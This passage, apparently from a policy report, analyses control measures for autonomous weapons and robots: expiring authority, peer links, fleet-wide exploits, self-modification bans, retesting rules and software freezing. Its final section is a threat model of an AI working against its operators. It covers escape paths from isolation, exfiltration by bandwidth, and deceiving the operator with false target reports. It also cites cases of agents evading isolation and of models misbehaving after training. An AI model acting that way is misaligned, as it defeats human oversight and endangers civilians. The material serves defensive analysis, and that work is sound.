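| 1 minute | 1.2 km | 4.5 km² | 15 km² |
| 3 minutes | 3.6 km | 41 km² | 66 km² |
| 10 minutes | 12 km | 452 km² | 531 km² |

In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, the smallest circle, at 4.5 km², would contain about 22,600 people, and a circle of 452 km² would contain more than two million. The time limit shrinks the area where a mistake can happen, but the drone can still hit the wrong person inside it.

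A short limit also makes jamming more effective. If the enemy jams the last 5 km before a target, a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 250 seconds to cross that distance. With a one-minute limit, its weapon locks 3.8 km short of the target, while a ten-minute limit would be more than enough. If the drone loses its link only in the last kilometre, it needs 50 seconds, and the one-minute limit works. Onboard guidance in Ukraine already covers roughly that last kilometre, so short limits may hinder drones there less than commanders fear, unless the jamming starts much further out.

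The limit must also allow for ordinary radio trouble. Suppose the guardhouse computer sends the depot robot a renewal every ten seconds, and 20% of these messages are lost at random. If the gun locks after three missed renewals in a row, it will lock by accident about twice an hour. If it locks after six, this will happen about once every 55 hours. Real losses come in bursts, for example when the robot drives behind a metal shed, so the crew would have to measure them along the robot's route.

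The robot needs only a clock to enforce a time limit, and an ordinary quartz clock drifts by no more than a few seconds a day. An area limit depends on position readings, which an enemy may be able to falsify. Using both limits is sensible, as is having the robot count elapsed time on its own clock instead of taking the time from satellites.

Different functions can expire at different times. The depot robot could keep driving for an hour without contact, but its machine gun might lock after a minute. The gun can hit targets much further away than the robot can drive in that minute, so for this robot the limit on where the turret can point matters more than the limit on how far it can travel.

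The directive's rule on time and area is similar, but it doesn't require a weapon to lock itself after a fixed period. Testers could easily check such a requirement by cutting the link and timing how long the weapon stays live.

### Should a robot fight without a link?

The military argument for autonomy is that communications will fail in a serious war. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports a belief that autonomous weapons would allow operations where links are degraded or unavailable and older systems might not work. An essay in War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical as American forces prepare for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If a fleet stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming its signals. Autonomy also lets a robot operate without sending transmissions that could reveal its position.

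Speed is a second argument for autonomy. According to NDTV, the US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 states that fast warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, examined the pressure for speed in *When Speed Kills* (2019). If each side fears being slower than the other, both have a reason to hand decisions to machines sooner than they would like.

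War on the Rocks places human judgment mainly before deployment, when people authorise the use of force. Armies already accept this for artillery, since nobody can call back a shell in flight. But a shell lands within a minute or two and doesn't look for another target. A drone limited to about a minute of searching is similar, but one that searches for hours relies on a judgment made hours earlier. In that time, soldiers may surrender, a ceasefire may begin, or a family may drive into an area that had been empty.

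Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) focuses on how much damage a weapon can do before a person regains control. When a person approves each target, that person can stop the weapon after a fault causes one bad shot. An autonomous weapon may repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and every weapon with the same software may make it too.

Jamming adds to this risk because it can trigger lost-link behaviour in a whole group of drones at once. Suppose 50 drones start searching for targets without an operator, and each has a 1% chance of attacking something it shouldn't. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If all 50 have the same flaw and meet the same misleading scene, the chance of any wrong attack may be much lower, but all 50 could make the same mistake.

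The military case is stronger in some settings than in others. On open sea, far from shipping lanes, a drone that looks for warships will meet few civilians, and its operators may be unable to keep a link. At the depot, guards can reach the fence within minutes, so letting the robot choose targets alone would add a lot of danger for little military benefit.

### A working link does not guarantee control

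Supporters of human supervision may overestimate what a person can do with a good communications link. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that keeping people in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because they depend on information that machines have processed and may have very little time to question it.

If an operator needs three seconds to notice a mistake and press the stop button, a robot with a machine gun that fires 600 rounds a minute will already have fired 30 rounds. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, and three seconds is too long for that when the gun is aimed at a person.

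An operator's attention is also limited. Suppose each robot needs its operator for 40 seconds in every ten minutes. One person with ten robots is busy two-thirds of the time, and one with 15 has no time left. Requests will tend to arrive together, because an attack on the depot would cause several robots to need the operator at once.

In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they lacked communications equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace. They could have held their fire, but they had little information that would have made them doubt the system's classification.

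Expiring authority can have the same problem. A renewal every ten seconds means 360 an hour, so no operator will think about each one, and the guardhouse computer will have to send them automatically. The renewals then show that the link works, but not that anyone is watching. One remedy is to use automatic renewals only to keep the robot driving. The gun would unlock only when the operator presses a button for a particular target, and would lock again a minute later.

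## What is gained and lost by stopping robots from communicating with one another?

Full isolation removes peer links, which are direct communication links between robots. These links can carry four kinds of message. Robots send their positions so that they don't collide or search the same ground twice. They report what they have detected, and they claim tasks or hand them over. They can also relay an operator's orders to a robot that has lost contact with the operator but is still within radio range of other robots.

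### Three drones and three trucks

An operator approves attacks on three military fuel trucks, one of which matters more than the others, and sends three drones. Each drone has an 80% chance of destroying the truck it attacks. The table compares four ways of assigning the drones to trucks. With peer links, the drones attack one after another, and each learns whether the previous attack worked before it commits to a truck.

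| How the drones choose | Trucks destroyed on average | Chance of destroying the most important truck |
|---|---|---|
| No links, each picks a truck at random | 1.8 | 61% |
| No links, all attack the most important truck | 1.0 | 99% |
| No links, operator assigns one truck each before take-off | 2.4 | 80% |
| Peer links, next drone takes over if an attack fails | 2.4 | 99% |

If three drones each pick one of three trucks at random, they choose three different trucks only 22% of the time. Larger groups do worse. When a large group has as many drones as targets and no coordination, about 37% of the targets get no drone. Assigning targets before take-off recovers most of the loss, so an army that knows its targets in advance loses fairly little by doing without peer links. It loses much more if the targets move or the drones have to find them first. These figures are calculated for hypothetical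 drones, and bad weather, jamming and poor maps would also make a real group slower and less accurate.

The most important safety loss is that robots can't pass warnings to one another. Suppose the first drone's camera shows a school bus pulling up beside the trucks, and the operator calls off the attack. The third drone is behind a hill and doesn't receive the order. The first drone could relay it over a peer link, but without that link the third drone continues the attack.

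If an operator's order has an independent 70% chance of reaching each of three drones, all three receive it only 34% of the time. If any drone that receives the order can relay it to the others, the chance that all three get it rises to 97%. A jammer near the target would probably affect all three at once, which would make the gain smaller. The operator should also sign the order digitally so that a hijacked drone can't forge one.

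### One mistake, many robots

Peer links can also spread mistakes. Suppose each drone mistakes a civilian van for a military truck 5% of the time, and the drones' errors are independent. If three drones look at the van separately and attack only when all three agree, they attack it by mistake about once in 8,000 cases. If each drone instead accepts whatever any other drone reports, one error is enough, and the group gets it wrong 14% of the time, nearly three times as often as a single drone. An authentication tag doesn't help, because the false report does come from a member of the group.

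A mistaken report is harder to notice when robots repeat it. If one drone passes on another's report, a third may count two sightings where there was only one. Designers can reduce the problem by labeling every report with the robot and sensor that made the observation, so that each receiver counts it once.

Groups of robots can also behave in ways that no test of a single robot would reveal. Suppose each depot robot has an alert level that controls how fast it patrols. A noise raises the level, which then halves every second. Engineers then link two robots so that each second, each one also adds 60% of its partner's level to its own. A lorry backfires and raises the first robot's level to 10. A second later the two levels are 5 and 6, then 6.1 and 6, and the total keeps growing by 10% a second until both robots are at full alert. Without the link, the first robot's level would have kept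 falling. If the robots added 40% instead of 60%, the total would fall too.

Testers can catch this by running the two robots together, but larger groups soon become too complicated to test fully. If each robot can be in ten relevant states, two robots have 100 combinations and ten robots have ten billion.

### The Unitree flaws

The best-documented case of possible infection between robots involves commercial models made by the Chinese company Unitree. On 20 September 2025, security researchers disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave an attacker within radio range complete control of the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

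Andreas Makris, who found the flaw with Kevin Finisterre, told IEEE Spectrum that they had published a proof of concept that reboots a robot. They inferred that an infected robot could find others nearby and take them over without anyone's help, since the attack is wireless and gives full control. That is plausible, because a robot's own radio can send what an attacker's laptop sends. But the published demonstration did not show an infection spreading through a fleet. Sabouri (2026) therefore seems to overstate the evidence in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of attacks on four-legged robots, by writing that researchers had "demonstrated" exploits capable of spreading across fleets.

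The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers, records that in July Unitree said a fix might take years. The company then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found they did not fix the flaw. It is unclear whether a later update did.

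In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed a separate attack on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested whether the attack could spread, but only between two G1 robots in one room. Unitree had already changed its cloud service in July, which Laflamme said blocked the exact route he had used. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that the company released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this himself.

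None of this shows that military robots can infect one another. The same Modern Robotics & A.I. article describes three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and another could let an attacker lock out the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency reported no fix. These flaws are serious, but the article describes attacks on a single robot and doesn't mention any spread to others.

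Unitree added Bluetooth so that owners could set up their robots' Wi-Fi, and the robots didn't need it to communicate with each other. If the researchers are right, it could still have worked as a peer link. An army that bans peer links therefore has to check every radio on the robot, including those its suppliers added for convenience. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to turn Bluetooth off and use only isolated Wi-Fi networks. He said owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

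Robots can also endanger each other without any direct link. A researcher found that someone with a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others through their shared cloud service, so removing Bluetooth from the vacuums would not have helped. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he also saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers, though this doesn't mean anyone had hacked those machines. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the problem on its own servers in July 2026.

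### When does an infection spread?

Whether an infection grows depends on how many other robots each infected robot passes it to. If an infected robot meets c vulnerable robots before somebody cleans it, and infects each with probability p, the average number of new infections is

R = c × p

If each infected robot contacts five others and has a 0.3 probability of infecting each one, it infects 1.5 others on average, so R is 1.5. Those robots infect another 2.25 on average, and after ten rounds the average total is about 170 if the fleet is large enough. With two contacts, R is 0.6, and the infection dies out after reaching an average of 2.5 robots, including the first.

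R is an average, so luck matters early on. Even when R is 1.5, an infection has about a 32% chance of dying out because the first few infected robots happen not to infect any others. An infection that takes hold slows down later, as infected robots increasingly meet others that already have it. If robots meet at random, it would reach about 58% of a large fleet.

According to the formula, an army can lower R by reducing contacts or making some robots immune. Checking robots every night instead of every second night might halve the number of contacts. If a third of the robots are immune, R falls from 1.5 to 1, and with any more than that the infection can't keep growing. But making robots immune requires a fix for the flaw. A database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON conference, had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 robot-specific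 flaws, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

Real robots don't meet at random. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that any spread of the 2025 Unitree flaw would depend on how owners configure, patch and use their robots. A dozen robots charging side by side in a shed have many contacts, unlike a robot alone in a laboratory. An attacker can also increase the number of contacts by steering a robot towards others. AHA! describes a scenario in which someone captures a robot sent to a hostage scene or a bomb and walks it towards other robots to infect them.

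### Between open links and silence

Armies have options between unrestricted communication among robots and none. They can limit the messages robots send each other, divide the fleet into separate groups, run different software on different robots, or have robots coordinate by watching each other.

With a fixed message format, a robot can send only a few numbers, such as its position, the time and a code for what it has seen. The receiver drops any message that has the wrong length or an impossible value, such as a position 500 metres from where the sender was a second ago. The messages have no room for a file, and the program that reads them can be small enough to check thoroughly. If this cut the chance of infection from 0.3 to 0.1, R would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 even with five contacts. The robots could still share targets and relay a stop order. But a plausible false sighting would fit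 the format, and the robots couldn't send a picture that might expose the mistake.

Dividing the fleet sets a firm limit on direct spread. If 1,000 robots work in groups of five with no links between groups, an infection that travels only over peer links can reach at most five robots, or 0.5% of the fleet, however high R is. That limit no longer holds if a mechanic connects the same laptop to every group. Groups also can't pass warnings to one another, so a robot may miss a stop order that a robot from another group, flying within sight, could have relayed.

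Software diversity means running different programs on robots that do the same job, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. If half of each group runs unrelated software, an infection that works on only one version can spread to only half the robots in the group, and R falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The versions have to be mixed within each group, because giving one group the first version and another group the second would leave R at 1.5 within each group.

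Diversity can make losing the whole fleet less likely without reducing average losses. Suppose any version has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that destroys every robot running it. With one version, the army has a 10% chance of losing the whole fleet. With two independent versions split equally across the fleet, it has an 18% chance of losing half and a 1% chance of losing everything. The average loss is 10% of the fleet either way, but total loss is ten times less likely with two versions. The drawback is that the army has to develop and test both versions and check that they work together.

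Buying different models doesn't guarantee that robots have different flaws. All Unitree models, both four-legged and humanoid, use firmware derived from the same codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database. A cheaper measure is to give each robot its own keys. Sabouri reports that Boston Dynamics does this for its four-legged Spot, whereas Unitree's robots have had credential weaknesses that affected whole fleets. Separate keys stop an attacker from using one robot's credentials on another, but they don't help against flaws that can be exploited without a key.

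Robots can also coordinate without sending anything, as birds in a flock keep their distance by watching their neighbours. A drone could follow the one ahead and turn when it turns. This is hard to jam and leaves almost no way for malicious software to pass between drones. But a camera can't show which truck another drone has chosen or that the operator has cancelled the attack, and an enemy drone might join the group and lead it off course. The runaway alert at the depot could also happen again if each robot reacted to seeing its partner speed up.

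Robots that watch their neighbours instead of using radio cannot work as far apart. For example, three drones searching side by side might each cover a strip 200 metres wide. With radio, they can fly 200 metres apart and cover 600 metres at once. If they must stay within 50 metres to see each other reliably, their strips overlap and they cover only 300 metres, so the search takes twice as long. Fog or darkness would slow it further.

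The two depot robots have little need for a peer link, because the guardhouse is in contact with both and can pass on a sighting after a person has looked at the video. A link is easier to justify for the three drones, because a relayed order may be the only way to stop the drone behind the hill. A narrow link that carries only positions, target claims and signed stop orders would preserve most of that benefit, as long as no drone attacks something solely because another drone reported it.

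## What does a ban on self-modification forbid, and what does it achieve?

A ban on self-modification is meant to stop a robot from changing by learning on duty, which it can do even without a network connection or a link to other robots. The ban can't cover every change, because a robot that could not change at all could not note a pothole and drive round it.

### Seven kinds of change

The table lists seven changes that the depot robot might make without asking anyone, roughly from the least to the most far-reaching.

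| Change | Example at the depot | Should a ban cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a map | Marks a new pothole | No |
| Tuning a controller after damage | Gives one motor more power because a track is slipping | No, within limits that testers have checked |
| Keeping a memory of past events | Records that a white lorry passes the gate every night | Only where the memory can affect the gun or the alarm |
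| Online learning | Adjusts its vision model after each patrol | Yes for recognising people and targets; elsewhere only within tested limits |
| Choosing new intermediate goals | Decides to park on a bank for a better view of the gate | No, if the goal serves the current order and stays within its limits |
| Rewriting code | Replaces its own route planner | Yes |
| Designing a successor | Trains a vision model for the robot that will replace it | Yes, until a person approves the result |

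Most of these answers depend on how long the change lasts and whether it can affect whom the robot shoots at. Recording a pothole on the map has little effect on anyone's safety. The slipping track is also easy to deal with, because the robot changes a single number. If the software may add up to 20% more power, testers can try the whole range before the robot goes on duty.

Intermediate goals are harder to ban. An order to watch the north gate doesn't tell the robot where to stand, so it has to choose a spot and a route. A ban on new goals would therefore ban planning. But a robot that is free to plan can also choose an intermediate goal that nobody thought to forbid, such as pushing a guard's parked bicycle off the bank to get a better view. Designers can reduce the problem by limiting plans to a list of permitted actions that includes driving and turning the camera but not moving other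 people's things.

A ban on self-modification should stop a robot from rewriting its own code, because doing so can undo every other limit. For example, software that can replace the route planner can probably also delete the check that keeps the turret within its permitted arc.

A ban that covered only changes a robot makes to itself would not cover the case in the last row, because the depot robot could train a model for its replacement while staying exactly as its testers approved it. The rule should therefore require a person's approval for any software a robot produces, whichever machine will run it.

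### Frozen software, changing behaviour

A robot's behaviour can change even when its software doesn't. Suppose the approved program stops reporting a vehicle to the guardhouse after that vehicle has passed 20 times without incident. The robot won't report the 21st visit, although nobody has changed its code or learned parameters. An enemy who works this out can send the same vehicle past 20 times so that the next visit goes unreported.

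Stored data can work as instructions. A program that reads its route from a file will follow whatever route the file contains. A language model that reads its own notes before each decision may treat people carrying ladders as harmless if a note describes them that way. For the guards' purposes, a robot that writes such files itself is modifying itself, even though a check of its software would find nothing wrong.

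Recent experiments show that this effect can be large. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained LocoFormer, a walking and driving controller, on a wide variety of simulated robots and gave it an unusually long memory of recent movements. On real robots, it coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases, it fell over in early attempts and used its memory of those falls to do better in later ones. Its parameters stayed the same throughout, although the improvement would look like learning to an observer.

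Memory can also make a system less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied software agents that improve themselves in several ways, including by storing past experience. Some agents lost part of their safety behaviour as the memories accumulated. This is a warning for robot designers, but because the agents had no bodies, we can infer little about how often the same thing would happen to robots on patrol.

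The simplest remedy is to wipe the memory. If the depot robot keeps its map but deletes everything else each morning, every patrol starts from nearly the same state. Testers should then try the robot with both an empty memory and a full night's memory. However, a robot with no memory of earlier nights reports the same harmless lorry every night, and guards who get the same alert 30 times tend to stop reading it.

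New surroundings can also change a robot's behaviour, even if it has no memory. An autonomous weapon fires when its surroundings match a general description of a target, so its user cannot determine in advance exactly who or what it will strike (ICRC, 2026). This is true even if the weapon's software is frozen. If the weapon also learns, the description itself can change, which gives the user a second source of uncertainty.

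### The Geneva clause on learning

The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva covers learning in a single clause. Under the draft, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

The draft does not define "mission parameters". The measure just before this clause calls for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so the term probably means these limits, not the learned parameters inside a vision model. A weapon could therefore keep learning throughout its mission without breaching the clause. For example, if its vision model gradually learned to classify civilian pickups as military trucks, the weapon would attack pickups even though its target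 list still contained only military trucks.

Another measure in the same draft might cover this. Under it, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, to make sure the weapon still complies with international humanitarian law. The term "modification" may not include changes the weapon makes by itself. If it does, a weapon that learned every day would need a daily legal review, and in practice its owner would have to stop it from learning.

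*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting on 28 January at which the chair presented the draft to observers, including campaign groups and states outside the convention. Some were uneasy about the word "significantly". Some also pointed out that AI systems are continuously updated, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification.

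The word "significant" is a problem because the draft gives no way to measure it, and the army using the weapon would presumably decide what counts. Small changes also add up. If the depot robot moves its patrol boundary outwards by two metres a night, no single change looks significant, but after a month it is patrolling 60 metres beyond the fence. The clause would work better if it limited the total change from what a person approved.

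But deleting the word would also cause trouble. A drone with a weak battery may need to cut its mission short, and one that detects a crowd may need to leave part of its area alone. Both changes to mission parameters make the weapon less dangerous. A better rule might let the weapon make any reduction to its area, mission length or target types by itself, but let only a person expand them, however slightly. An enemy could exploit this by tricking the weapon into giving up, which is a military problem but a much smaller danger to civilians.

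The clause seems to have survived into the final report of September 2026. It was apparently paragraph 37(d) in the draft of 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said that his changes there were mainly stylistic, and that the text now used "material" throughout because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. It's hard to see how "material" is any clearer. Türkiye expressed a reservation about paragraph 36(d) the next evening, according to another United Nations transcript, which would have been pointless if the limit on changing mission parameters had been removed. It is less certain which adverb the final version uses.

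The experts also cut wording that might have restricted learning more broadly. The chair's draft of 3 September had already dropped "explainable" but still called for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. According to the United Nations, a delegate from Nottingham University that afternoon defined predictability as being able to anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. A weapon that keeps learning would often not meet that definition, even if its mission parameters never changed. Human Rights Watch found that the adopted report contained none of the four terms. For anyone worried about learning weapons, losing them probably mattered more than any change of adverb.

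The surviving clause, like the other elements, is also not binding, so a state can let its weapons learn in use as long as it believes that they comply with existing law. Stop Killer Robots told the same afternoon session that states might now read the measures in paragraph 37 as an "optional menu".

### Retesting under the Pentagon's directive

The 2023 version of the American Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after any further change to a weapon that has been through its initial operational tests. Testers check that the weapon's critical safety features still work by running regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version, with automated tools where possible. They also look for new operating states, such as a mode that the weapon did not have before. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of something that can change a weapon's operating state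 and so require new tests.

Under the directive, a robot that learns every night would need new tests every morning. The directive therefore comes close to ruling out online learning in important functions, although it doesn't mention a ban.

This procedure does not suit learned models well. The depot robot may have the same operating states before and after retraining, such as patrolling, tracking and aiming. A tester who compares the two lists of states then finds no difference, though every parameter in the vision model has changed. The useful test is to show both versions the same few thousand pictures and see where their answers differ.

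Even if it passes its tests, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, its targets or the places where it will operate differ substantially from those that officials approved. CSIS asked whether retraining a model on new data makes it a new system for this purpose. It could count as the same system because the program that runs the model is unchanged, or as a new one because the behaviour that officials approved came from the old parameters.

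If every retraining counts as a change that needs new approval, three of the department's most senior officials would have to meet even when a model is retrained only because Russian troops have repainted their trucks. But if no retraining counts, a long series of small ones could produce a weapon that the officials would never have approved. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a compromise for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes which changes it intends to make and how it will check each one, and can then make those changes without a new application. A similar plan for a weapon might fix the types of target, the test pictures and the pass mark in advance. Engineers could then retrain the model as often as they liked, and would go back to the officials only to change one of those.

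All this concerns changes that people make. In DARPA's experiments with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software flew in mock dogfights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The X-62A was a research aircraft with safety pilots on board, so an army could not simply copy that pace, but the experiments suggest that software can change quickly without rewriting itself.

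### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The main argument for freezing a robot is that a test describes only the version that took it. Suppose testers send people past the depot robot 3,000 times, and it never once aims at a guard. If it wrongly aims with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^3000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. For any large number of trials n without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

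An upper bound of 0.1% is not very reassuring for an armed robot. If the robot meets 20 people a night, it has 7,300 encounters a year, and at a failure rate of 0.1% it would aim at about seven guards. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, most of which would have to be simulated.

If the robot learns overnight, the 3,000 trials apply only to Monday's version, and Tuesday's version is untested. Running 300 trials each morning would already be a lot of work for the crew, and it would only bring the bound for that day's version down to 1%. If the 1,000 robots in a fleet learn separately, they become 1,000 different robots, and it would take three million trials to give each of them the 0.1% bound for a single day.

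The old result still has some value. If the robot has changed only how it steers, it probably recognises guards as well as before. But that is an argument from how the robot's parts fit together, and it is weaker when the change is in a neural network, where the same parameters help to recognise guards, cooks and lamp posts.

Freezing the software keeps the robot the same, but the bound holds only if the conditions also stay the same. Suppose that only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow. The bound for snow alone is about 10%, so the testers can rule out very little there. In snow, the frozen robot is just as untested as one that has been learning, and the learning robot might be better at recognising people in thick coats. Supporters of freezing sometimes overlook that a frozen robot needs new trials when the season, the site or the enemy's methods change, even if its software hasn't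 changed.

### Experiments with learning and adaptation

Neural networks tend to lose old skills while they learn new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) trained one network on a series of Atari video games in turn. With ordinary training it could never play more than one of them, because each new game overwrote what it had learned before. When they made the parameters that mattered most for earlier games harder to change, the network could play several, though not as well as separate networks that had each learned one game. The depot robot might similarly get worse at recognising people in rain as it learned to recognise them in snow.

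Learning can also damage behaviour seemingly unrelated to the lesson. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without warning them. The model then gave malicious or dangerous answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the insecure code alone was not the cause.

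Researchers deliberately retrained this language model, and a robot's vision model would not develop opinions. The result is still relevant to the retesting rule, because testers who repeated only the coding tests after this training would have missed the worst changes.

Physical machines have a longer history of adapting, with both good and bad results. In 2015, Cully and colleagues broke or removed legs on a six-legged robot, and it usually found a new way to walk in less than two minutes. The researchers had used a simulation to prepare a map of about 13,000 ways of walking. After the damage, the robot tried a few promising ones and used the results to choose the next.

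O'Connell and colleagues (2022) did something similar for wind with a system called Neural-Fly. They trained a neural network on 12 minutes of flight data and then kept it fixed during flight, when the drone adjusted only the few numbers that set how it combined the network's outputs. The drone followed its course in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second much more accurately than drones with standard adaptive controllers.

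In both cases the researchers did most of the learning beforehand and left the machine a narrow choice. This is good evidence for letting a robot adapt its movement within limits, but not for letting a weapon learn what to shoot, where it can't simply recover from a wrong guess and try again.

Even a narrow adaptive system can fail badly. In November 1967 an American X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's control system could adjust only how strongly it reacted to deviations. After the plane came out of a spin, the system kept its reactions too strong, and the plane oscillated until it broke apart. An electrical disturbance and the pilot's disorientation had helped to cause the spin, so the adaptive system was only one cause of the crash.

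### Does any fielded weapon learn in use?

No army or manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed that a fielded weapon changes its own learned parameters during operations. In Ukraine, developers retrain the drones' models before takeoff.

A one-way attack drone has little practical reason to learn in flight, because it has only a few minutes to do so and then destroys itself along with anything it learned. Sending its footage back to a workshop does much more to improve the fleet. A robot that patrols the same fence for years would gain more from learning on the job, but its behavior would also have time to drift.

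Weapons have adapted in simpler ways for decades. Many military radars continually adjust how strong an echo must be to count as an object, so that rain or waves don't fill the screen with false alarms. This is not usually called learning, because the radar responds to current conditions by following a fixed rule. But there is no sharp boundary between such a radar and a vision model that retrains itself, and an outsider can't tell where a weapon falls between the two by watching it operate. The lack of confirmed cases of weapons that retrain themselves is therefore only moderate evidence that none exist.

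### How engineers freeze a robot

The most direct method is to store the software in memory that the robot cannot write to. A memory chip can have a separate connection that must carry a voltage before its contents can change. If that connection runs through a switch behind the maintenance hatch, no software fault can alter the stored program while the hatch is closed. Learned parameters, such as those of the vision model, have to be on the protected chip too, because they are more important to protect than the program.

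Read-only storage protects the original software, but the robot runs a copy in its working memory. An intruder who gets in through a flaw could alter that copy, and the change would last until the robot restarts. Restarting the robot every morning limits the change to at most a day.

Engineers can also make the robot check its software at start-up. A small program that nobody can change holds the developer's public key and uses it to verify the signature on the next program before running it. Each program then verifies the one after it. If the signature also covers the file of learned parameters, changing one parameter out of a hundred million makes the check fail. The designers have to decide what the robot should do if the check fails. Refusing to start is safe at the depot, but a crew under attack might prefer a robot that starts with its gun locked and can still drive away.

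A check at start-up cannot detect later changes to a robot that runs for three weeks, so the robot should repeat the check at intervals. Checking also doesn't protect maps and memories, which carry no developer's signature because the robot must be able to write them. Designers can restrict these files to a fixed format and a maximum age, and make sure that no program treats their contents as commands.

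Where a robot needs to adapt, engineers can put fixed limits around the part that changes. An adaptive program proposes each movement, and a small frozen program checks it and overrides it if necessary. For driving, the check can be simple. A robot that moves at speed v and can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 3 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, that is 2.25 metres. If the range finder detects anything closer than, say, 4 metres ahead, the frozen program brakes, whatever the adaptive program has learned about the track.

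The frozen program can only check measurable quantities, such as a distance, a speed or a turret angle, against a limit. It cannot check whether the figure by the gate is a guard, because that would take a second vision model as good as the first. Fixed limits therefore work much better for driving than for recognising targets. The depot robot could safely learn to handle a worn track, while its vision model and everything connected to its gun stay frozen until a person approves a new version.

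## Would isolation contain an AI that works against its operators?

Freezing a robot's software doesn't help if the software already has aims its operators would reject. A vision model that tells guards from lorries can make mistakes, but it can't plan to deceive anyone. But suppose the army gives the depot robot a general AI model, which understands spoken orders, plans how to carry them out and reports back in plain English. Suppose also that its training went wrong and it sometimes works against its operators.

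The argument that isolation would contain such an AI has four premises:

1. The AI can act only through paths that its designers know about.
2. The people and machines at the other end of those paths pass nothing harmful on.
3. The AI cannot change itself.
4. The harm that the AI can do while isolated is acceptable.

This argument is attractive because nobody has to find out what the AI wants. But all four premises have to hold. Someone who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 81% sure that all four hold.

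### Paths that nobody counted

After isolation, the depot robot still has its order radio, video transmitter, satellite receiver, cameras and maintenance port. It also has tracks and a turret, which engineers can easily overlook when listing data connections. The robot can park in front of the second robot's camera, so removing the peer link doesn't completely separate the two.

Designers may also miss a path, as an army might with the Bluetooth radio in a Unitree robot. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The incident is a reason to test isolation before relying on it, but it is weak evidence of how well a military robot's isolation would hold, because these were software agents and not robots.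 The Navy did not blame an AI working against its operators for either its runaway Fire Scout or the incident with its uncrewed vessel in California, so neither is a military equivalent.

A robot does have one advantage over a large computer network, which is that a technician can take it apart and count the radios.

The known paths differ greatly in how much they can carry. Suppose the AI has 10 billion parameters of one byte each, or 10 gigabytes in total. If the robot could send only a 20-byte status message every second, an eight-hour patrol would carry 576,000 bytes, and sending a full copy of the AI would take about 48 years at one patrol a day. A video link at 5 megabits per second could carry the same copy in about four and a half hours. Something in the guardhouse would still have to store the copy, so designers should have the guardhouse computer display the pictures and discard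 any other data that arrives with them. Either channel could still carry a short misleading message.

### An operator who believes the robot

Much of what the operator knows about the far side of the depot comes from the robot. A hostile AI could report that a cook holding a broom by the north gate is an armed intruder, and ask for permission to fire. The operator would check the video, but the AI also controls where the camera points.

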